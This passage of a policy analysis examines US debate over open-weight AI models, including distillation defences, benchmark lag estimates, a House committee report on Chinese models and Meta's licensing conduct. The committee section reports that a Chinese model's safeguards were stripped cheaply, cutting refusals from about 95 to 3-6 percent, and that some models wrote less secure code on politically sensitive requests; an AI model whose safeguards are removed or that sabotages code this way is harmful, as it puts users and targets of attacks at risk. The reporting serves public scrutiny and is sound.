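While Congress debated, the laboratories tried on their own to stop distillers. In October Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic limits who can read Claude's full reasoning, screens requests for attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive.

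It also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. In July, however, Chhabra had spoken of closing millions a week. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless he counted every account that resellers opened and the October figure counts only those caught trying to extract reasoning.

These measures cost Anthropic revenue that it described as meaningful, because it turned away paying customers whose requests ran to trillions of tokens. It admitted that laboratories have an incentive to do nothing about distillation, since distillers pay for what they take. It also asked other laboratories and cloud providers to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers will move to a model that is easier to copy.

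The defences also burden legitimate customers. Some developers had to rewrite software that uses Claude. Anthropic says its screening wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but that could still mean hundreds of mistakes per million legitimate requests. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September.

If the defences keep working, the case for legislation weakens. Zhou reports that Sacks made roughly this point in October, suggesting that companies' own safeguards could reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models. But Anthropic's results are only a few weeks old and cover one company, and distillers have a strong incentive to look for new methods.

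For an American open-weight developer, these defences matter more than either bill. The screening is based on what a customer requests, so a start-up in Ohio that tries to collect Claude's reasoning can expect the same treatment as a laboratory in Beijing. To help that start-up, Congress would have to stop Anthropic from deciding what its service reveals and to whom, not just decline to restrict distillation, and that is much more than Zuckerberg openly asks for in his essay.

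## Whether looser rules would make American open-weight models competitive

Zuckerberg's requests rest on the claim that rules on data and distillation hold American open-weight models back, and that easing the rules would let those models lead. The models are certainly behind, but it is less clear that the rules are the reason, because several other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

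### How far behind open-weight models are

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed model, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates both figures from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

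The result depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 52 days behind when paying customers began using it on 23 October. The method also ignores models that laboratories have built but not released.

Other researchers get somewhat different numbers:

- Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. It puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
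- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, and arrives at 4.4 months. The length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lead of 4.4 months meant that they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Public test questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to them, so estimates from public tests are probably too low.

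The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a slightly lower estimate. In the institute's tests, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them.

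| Source | Open-weight lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Ergo) | Date on which a closed model first had the same score |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average in 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Length of tasks a model can finish |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 months (private tests) | 17 separate benchmarks |
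| Epoch AI | 6–7 months | Cybersecurity |
| AISI | 4–7 months | Cybersecurity |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla found that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But the lags Raschka measured on release day have gone up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

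### How many people use them

In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a similar service, open-weight models handled 54 percent of tokens on 25 August, down from a record 62 percent three days earlier. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the rise in open-weight use mainly to Chinese models.

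These services attract developers who shop around, and their data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the open-weight share of the whole market. They also leave out companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers, which lowers the estimate. Tokens measure volume rather than spending. A company might send a million routine requests to a cheap model and still pay more for the few thousand hard ones it sends to Claude.

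### The House committees' report

On 20 November two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began in April and covered the models' origin, training data and possible unauthorized distillation. The committees also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

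They used three companies as case studies, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes in detail:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant deals with about 80,000 messages and other interactions between guests and hosts a day, and another model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
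- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.
- DoorDash told the committees that it had authorized and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a significant scale, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Replacing one that was built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately.

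Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three had broken the law. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, which is possible because anyone can download the weights.

The committees made five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on the leading website for open models.
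2. Companies choose them for their cost, because they can customize them, and because they perform nearly as well as the best. The United States has no competitive alternative at that price. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
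4. China publishes weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, with support from state policy and capital, and has begun to make money from it.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The committees cited research finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. In a foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume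 a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. That conclusion is roughly in line with the British estimate but more alarming than Epoch AI's.

The low cost of removing safeguards is a problem with open weights in general, so replacing Chinese models with American ones would not solve it. The findings about code and dependence are more specific to China.

### Why Chinese companies lead in open weights

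The main reason American open-weight models lag is probably that the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. In Mozilla's ranking of 1 September, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the United States would immediately lead in open-weight models without any change in the law.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason not to publish its model's weights, since it sells access to the model. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible while open ones catch up on the old tasks. Some people at the laboratories also object in principle. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China’s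 open AI strategy is changing the race*). The American companies that do publish capable models often make their money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computing power, so both can profit when other people run a free model.

Chinese developers' shortage of computing power should hold them back, but it also gives them a reason to publish their models' weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it could not keep up with demand. Krywko explains that publishing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, so it can reach far more users than Moonshot could serve itself. An American laboratory that can serve its own customers gains less from publishing its weights.

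Companies adopt Chinese models partly because of price. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 60 percent of the price. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

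Looser rules on training data would do little to lower token prices. A developer pays for training data once, but the price of a token depends mostly on the cost of running the model and how large a loss the company can accept.

Chinese companies may be able to accept larger losses because of state support. The chairmen mention state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. They also quote an instruction from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". This is better evidence of the government's aims than of how much its money has helped.

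Beijing could also withdraw its support for open models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals. According to the chairmen, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed such restrictions, American open-weight models could take the lead by default.

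The committees also blame distillation. They cite an 8 September advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six leading Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation campaigns, likely with Beijing's awareness. Officials agree that the campaigns happened, but that does not establish how much distillation contributed.

If distillation contributed a great deal to the Chinese models, that supports Zuckerberg's request on distillation better than anything in his essay does, because Chinese laboratories would be learning from Claude and ChatGPT while American developers who respect the terms of service could not. The chairmen agree that Chinese laboratories are learning from these models, but they want to stop the practice rather than let American developers do the same.

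Their evidence on training data supports his case less. They cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms, which pay people to write examples and grade answers, earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories, but they did not confirm the figure. American laboratories can buy the same service, so looser copyright enforcement gives Chinese developers no advantage in obtaining this kind of data.

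### American closed models follow the same rules

The main problem with Zuckerberg's explanation is that American closed models lead the world under the same training-data rules. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, yet every closed-model score in Raschka's comparison for 3 December came from its models. American copyright law may make frontier models more expensive, but it evidently has not stopped companies from building them.

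American open-weight models were also more competitive in earlier years under the same copyright statute. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the frontier, closer than Kimi K3 was in 2026, although authors were already suing Meta over its training data. Zuckerberg could answer that Meta had been using books from pirate libraries, so its success may show what a laboratory can do with fewer restrictions, and that the legal risk looks much greater after Anthropic's settlement. Both points are fair, but by 2026 Meta had also changed its strategy and kept its best model closed for months.

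Zuckerberg's best reply is that the same rules are riskier for a company that publishes its weights. If a model reproduces passages from a novel, the company can correct or withdraw every copy only if it has kept the model closed. Authors can also search an open-weight model for their books without filters or limits on the number of questions.

If a court decided that the weights contain copies of the books, publishing the weights could count as distributing the books. Statutory damages are awarded per work, so they would not multiply with each download, but wide distribution could persuade a court to choose a higher amount. A start-up that gives its model away may also have very little income to pay for a settlement.

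This argument would connect the law to the decision to keep models closed, but Zuckerberg names no American laboratory that withheld its weights because of copyright. The laboratories also have strong commercial reasons to keep their models closed, and these would remain if Congress removed the legal risk. Amodei's stated objection to open weights is about safety. Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all published weights in 2026 despite the legal risk.

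Even if the reply is right, it supports a narrower change than the one Zuckerberg wants. Congress could limit what a developer owes for weights it has already published, or lower statutory damages for developers who publish. If the rules were loosened for all American laboratories, American open-weight models might gain on Kimi, but there would be no reason to expect them to gain on Claude, because the looser rules would apply to Anthropic too.

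### What each request could add

Ergo was 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Looser data rules alone would close that gap only if the extra data produced nearly three months of progress. A laboratory could test this by training a model twice, once with the books and articles that carry a legal risk and once without, and comparing the scores. Zuckerberg reports no such test. A small developer that now avoids all copyrighted material could benefit from looser rules, but a company that can afford to buy and scan books would gain little, at least under Judge Alsup's reading of the law.

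The possible gain from distillation is easier to estimate. An American developer can already distil an open-weight model, by any technique, if the licence permits it. The best of these models is about three months behind Claude Fable 5.2 in general, and perhaps six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. A right to train on Claude's answers would let the developer learn from the stronger model, but without access to its probabilities and full reasoning.

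That might be enough to overtake the Chinese open-weight models, since Claude is the better teacher, but probably not to overtake Claude itself. The lead over China could also be short, whatever the rules on data, because a Chinese laboratory could download the new American model on the day of its release and distil it with full access to the weights.

### What Washington is considering instead

When Zuckerberg's essay appeared, the Trump administration had reportedly already made one concession to open-weight developers by leaving their models out of its voluntary safety tests. This spared developers a possible delay before release, but it didn't address training data or distillation. Because the tests were voluntary, the advantage over closed models was small.

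Three weeks after the essay, on 1 September, a House subcommittee approved Representative Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, lists as H.R. 10152. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans' office, the Commerce Department would look for barriers that keep people from using American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove them, and develop policies to help the models compete. It would also assess models from adversary countries for censorship, accuracy, weak safeguards and risks to Americans' data, supply chains and national security. It would publish the results and compare the foreign models' cost, performance and adoption with those of American models.

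Evans's office does not mention the rules on training data or distillation in its summary. The department could conceivably report that copyright lawsuits are a barrier, but it would be studying why people do not use American models rather than why companies have trouble building them. Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of a double standard, because the government would promote American models while publicizing the risks of foreign ones. But an accurate comparison might not favor the American models, since one made in December would have shown Kimi ahead.

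The chairmen's report makes twelve recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. For the first, the chairmen want a national initiative on open-weight models. They also asked President Trump to give developers of these models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products. They think government use would make private companies more confident in those products.

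They propose tracking Chinese models through a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Anysphere's customers could then have seen that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also reports proposals to evaluate Chinese models systematically and bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

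The chairmen agree with Zuckerberg that American open-weight models matter and are behind, but their publicized recommendations do not include the looser training-data rules he requested. They also want to punish extraction, which would tighten the rules on distillation. They could still leave American developers alone, as Huizenga's bill almost certainly would.

### Restrictions or support

Zuckerberg objected that restricting Chinese models would leave Americans with worse AI. That was true in December, but the difference was not large. A company that switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would have lost about three months of progress, which might matter for difficult programming but may hardly matter for summarizing support calls. DoorDash's answers suggest that, for some companies, switching would take months in a few cases and very little time in most.

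A general ban would be difficult to enforce, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into a product. Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban limited to the government and its contractors, like those in the Senate defence bill and the China FIREWALL Act, is more practical because the government can demand information from its suppliers. It would give American developers customers without improving their models.

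In November, the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the aim was to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. President Trump had just met Xi in Shenzhen and spoken warmly of China. Disclosure would cost little and leave the decision to each company. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research group that takes a hard line on China, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security in pursuit of lower initial costs. If he is right, disclosure will not change much unless the companies' customers object.

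Public support has a better chance of improving the models themselves. The July industry letter on open weights, hosted by Microsoft (2026), points out that open-source software now underlies most of the internet and is used throughout the US military and federal agencies. Federal computing power would help universities and start-ups, which often cannot afford to train a large model. It would help Amazon or Meta much less, because they already spend more than $100 billion a year on infrastructure. Government contracts could help developers of any size by providing revenue that free downloads do not.

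None of these measures gives Anthropic, OpenAI or Google much reason to publish their best models. The government could offer to pay one of them for the weights of a slightly older model. By Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 would have been enough to match Moonshot in December. The price would be high because the laboratory would lose sales. The government would also have to accept that nobody could recall the weights if they proved dangerous.

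## Meta's own interest and whether its conduct matches its argument

Zuckerberg presents his requests as ways to keep the United States ahead, but each would also benefit Meta. He never mentions advertising in the essay, according to a word count by PPC Land, a marketing news site. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, and that income is much of the reason open models suit it better than they suit its rivals.

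### What Meta stands to gain

Looser rules on training data would lower Meta's risk of further lawsuits like those that followed *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta also carries some of this risk for developers who pay to use Muse Spark through the Meta Model API. Under the API terms of 5 August 2026, archived by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, Meta covers a standard customer's damages if a court finds that the model's training data infringed someone's rights.

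Strict rules have one advantage for Meta, though, because it owns a lot of data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, confirms that the company trained Muse Spark on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its AI. A start-up has nothing comparable. Looser rules might therefore help small competitors more than Meta, relative to their size, so this request is less self-serving than it looks.

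The request on distillation suits Meta better. Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, calls it a direct commercial interest and cites Muse Glimmer, although that kind of distillation is not in dispute. Meta has more to gain from learning from other companies' models. Its own have trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can learn more from them than they can from it. If Meta took the lead, its interest would reverse.

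Meta also gains when capable models are cheap. Patience points out that every large laboratory has already paid for its training, so the question is how much revenue each gives up by publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up their main product, while Meta was never going to earn much from selling access to a model as small as Muse Glimmer. Even Meta's closed models are cheap. Muse Spark 1.2 launched at $4.25 per million output tokens, according to Willison, while *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the previous version, lists $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. The article quotes Zuckerberg saying that other laboratories have "very high margins", and notes that Meta can subsidize its models with advertising.

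This strategy has limits. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell 91 percent from a year earlier to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Open weights help a little, because Meta doesn't pay for the computing when people run a model on their own machines. But Meta also learns nothing about how they use the model, and Patience considers that information a lot to give up for a company that wants to build personal agents.

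### What Meta lets others learn from its models

Meta has changed its mind several times about whether others may train models on its models' answers.

| Model | Training other models on its answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Forbidden |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed, but a model that the developer distributes must have a name starting with "Llama" |
| Muse Glimmer | Allowed |
| Muse Spark through the API, August 2026 | Forbidden for competing models, unless Meta agrees in writing |

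Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets out the Llama rules. When Llama 2 came out, Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta had probably studied the competition and wanted some control over who used the model and for what. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users also needed a separate licence. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence has neither restriction, and a competitor may use the model as a teacher or to grade another model's answers.

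The API terms are much stricter. As far as Meta is concerned, customers own the answers they receive, but they may not use them to "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" a competing model. They also may not collect answers systematically for that purpose or try to reconstruct the model by querying it. They may, however, use the answers to test their own systems.

Five days before Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta revised these terms to widen the ban. In July, the clause on training with Meta's answers covered only competing models. The August version also covers other competing products and services, and helping somebody else build them. Meta also added the section containing the ban to those that still apply after a customer closes an account. Zuckerberg's essay defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but the revised terms further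 restrict customers from training on the answers they observe.

Zuckerberg's principle is consistent with Meta's conduct if it means only that developers may learn from models whose owners have chosen to share them, since Meta shares Muse Glimmer and protects the model it sells. But on that reading he does not disagree with Anthropic, which also wants to protect the model it sells. If the principle also covers models whose owners have not chosen to share them, he is asking Washington to protect something that Meta forbids.

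A company may fairly follow the existing rules while arguing for better ones. If only Meta dropped its ban, OpenAI could train on Muse Spark's outputs while Meta still could not train on GPT's. Zuckerberg could have offered to drop the ban if other companies dropped theirs, but he didn't do so in his passage on distillation. The ban may have little effect anyway, since Henderson and Lemley's doubts about enforcing such terms apply equally to Meta's.

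### Scraping Facebook and Instagram

Meta also protects the data on its platforms. The Meta Platform Terms restrict how developers use data they retrieve through its official tools, and Meta has sued companies that collect data without those tools. In January 2023 it accused Voyager Labs, a surveillance company, of using more than 38,000 fake accounts to scrape Facebook profiles. That suit is consistent with Zuckerberg's principle if the principle covers only data accessed lawfully, because Voyager allegedly gained access by deception.

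Meta's case against Bright Data is harder to reconcile with the principle. The dispute Meta lost in January 2024 was about readily observable information, on pages that anyone could see without logging in. Bloomberg had reported a year earlier that Meta had paid Bright Data to collect data from other websites.

Meta has a better reason to restrict scraping than to restrict distillation, because the scraped pages contain personal information. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept new privacy requirements after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of failing to protect users' data. Meta can therefore argue that it limits scraping to protect its users, but that argument does not extend to Muse Spark's answers, which belong to the customers who paid for them.

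Meta discloses little about its own scraping. The EU form has questions about the names of its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and the main sites they visited. Meta answered both by referring readers to a page for developers, and added that its crawlers are designed to respect standard web protocols. Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which includes commitments to respect copyright owners' opt-outs.

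### A discount in return for training data

Since August 2026, Meta has sold access to the same model at two prices. Muse Spark 1.2 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens at the standard rate, and $0.10 and $0.20 in the "contributor" tier. According to Meta's documentation, contributor customers get the lower price in return for letting the company train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports the same prices for the later Muse Spark 1.3 and compares the arrangement to free services paid for by advertising.

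A developer who uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens in a month would pay $210 at the standard rate or $14 at the contributor rate. Meta therefore gives up $196 for the right to learn from that developer's work.

This is a fairer deal than the authors in *Kadrey* got, because Meta asks first and offers something in exchange. It also shows that Meta will pay for training data when the owner can easily refuse. It doesn't prove that Meta should pay a similar price for books, because a record of a programmer working with an AI agent may teach a model things that another novel cannot, and Meta has always argued that no single book matters much.

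People who use the developer's product have less choice. Their words may also become training data, and the tier has no way to exclude particular traffic. Meta leaves the developer to publish a privacy policy and keep out confidential or personal information. It also warns that a model trained on this material may produce "similar or identical" output for other people.

### Whether Meta trained on other companies' models

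In December 2025 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta was using several outside models to train Avocado, the model that became Muse Spark. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, these included Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. All three are open-weight models whose licences generally allow such use, so training on them would not be unauthorized distillation. If the report is right, Meta was doing what Zuckerberg says open developers do.

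Meta's disclosure for the EU neither confirms nor refutes it. The form includes a question about which models generated the synthetic training data, and Meta answered only that it used "a collection of generative AI models". *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, scored the disclosure at 72 for transparency but 48 for usefulness.

If Muse Spark's training relied enough on Qwen, the ban on Chinese-derived models in the Senate's defence bill could cover it, and perhaps Muse Glimmer. Meta would then have a commercial reason to oppose restrictions on foreign open models, in addition to the reasons in Zuckerberg's essay.

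A second suspicion arose in September, when the developer Peter James examined the files of Muse, Meta's personal agent. In *Is Meta's Muse secretly running an OpenAI model?* (2026), he reports finding software for connecting to Claude, GPT and Kimi models. Nearly all of his sessions had run on Avocado, but one had probably used an OpenAI model.

James concluded that Meta was not distilling these models. His main evidence is that the OpenAI model's reasoning was encrypted, so Meta could see only the reply, the tool calls and sometimes a short summary. That makes it unlikely that Meta trained on the hidden reasoning, but output distillation needs only the replies. James found no sign that Meta had trained on the replies, and a company may connect to a rival's model because that model does some task better. There is no public evidence that Meta has distilled a closed model against its owner's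 terms.

### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights, two compressed versions of the model and a small companion model that speeds up text generation. It withheld the training data and training code. Patience complained on the day of the release that Meta had not disclosed the training recipe either. The October technical report discloses much of the recipe, but nobody outside Meta can rebuild the model from it because the training text remains private.

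Meta kept its promise to open Muse Spark 1.2. On 10 August it said it would release the weights in the "coming weeks", and it did so 66 days later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. Patience had wondered whether it would be a reduced variant, since Meta had promised only "an open weight version". The released model is large, at 816 billion parameters, and nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that the company cut it down. Meta did give the model extra safety training before release, so it may behave differently from the version Meta sells.

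Muse Glimmer is free for any use, but Muse Spark Open comes under a more restrictive licence, the new Muse Model License. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model without paying. Meta doesn't mention distillation in the announcement.

By then Meta also had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it had recently launched and wanted to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. This breaks no promise, because Zuckerberg had said only that Meta would resume releasing "some" open models. But Meta is selling its best model and publishing an older one, which is roughly what he might criticize in others. It still publishes far more than Anthropic does. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model from its release until Amazon's Ergo overtook it.

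Meta's record gives little assurance about the next release. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in July 2025 he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason to be careful about what the company published. That December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described him as personally involved in a turn towards paid models. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August 2026 without mentioning open weights, and five days later promised to publish them.

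### The charge that the appeal is self-serving

Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg that open models matter. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), he says people need shared access to them to defend things like voting systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he thinks only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's models, even fully open ones. He wants support for open models that goes beyond such corporate interests, and as much competition as possible.

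His objection is stronger against a policy that favours Meta in particular, such as large government contracts for its models, than against a general right to distil, which would also help Meta's competitors. He also understates how much a permissive licence allows. Anyone can modify Muse Glimmer and offer the result without Meta's approval, although they still depend on Meta for the next version.

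Patience's main criticism is that Zuckerberg presents two strategies as one. People who download Muse Glimmer are not using it as WhatsApp customers, and Meta's own assistant will keep running on Meta's servers whatever happens to the weights. He thinks open weights are meant to reach hardware where an agent can get the access to files, calendars and screens that Apple and Google deny other companies' apps. If so, publishing them does little to give billions of people an AI of their own, and Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power applies mainly to developers.

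Ars Technica described the release as another reboot of a struggling strategy. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) likewise suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum, and that openness gives it a political argument for government support. Both accounts are plausible and the timing supports them, but Meta's reasons for taking its position do not show whether the position is right.

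Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, objects to what people can do with the models. He writes in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that Meta does not hold its open models even to the weakened hate speech rules that apply on its platforms. Muse Glimmer's licence has no acceptable-use policy, which supports his claim. The same freedom makes the model attractive to developers, and Meta could hardly enforce such a policy on a model running on somebody's laptop.

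Zuckerberg can be right even though Meta stands to gain. Rights holders have a financial interest in licence fees, and Anthropic has one in stopping distillation, so ignoring every interested party would leave few people in the debate. Readers can check much of his appeal without trusting him, by comparing American and Chinese law, testing the open models, or judging whether learning from a model's answers harms its owner. Developers who already have Muse Glimmer also don't depend on Meta's goodwill, because Apache 2.0 gives them a permanent right to use it.

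Two parts of Zuckerberg's appeal require trust. One is the promise that Meta will keep publishing strong models once it has the rules it wants. Nothing obliges it to, and it is already holding back Muse Wonder. The other is his claim that restrictions on training data put American open models at a disadvantage. Only Meta knows which material its lawyers told it to leave out of Muse Spark and how much better the model would have been with it. Meta has not published a comparison, or even a list of the kinds of data it avoided.
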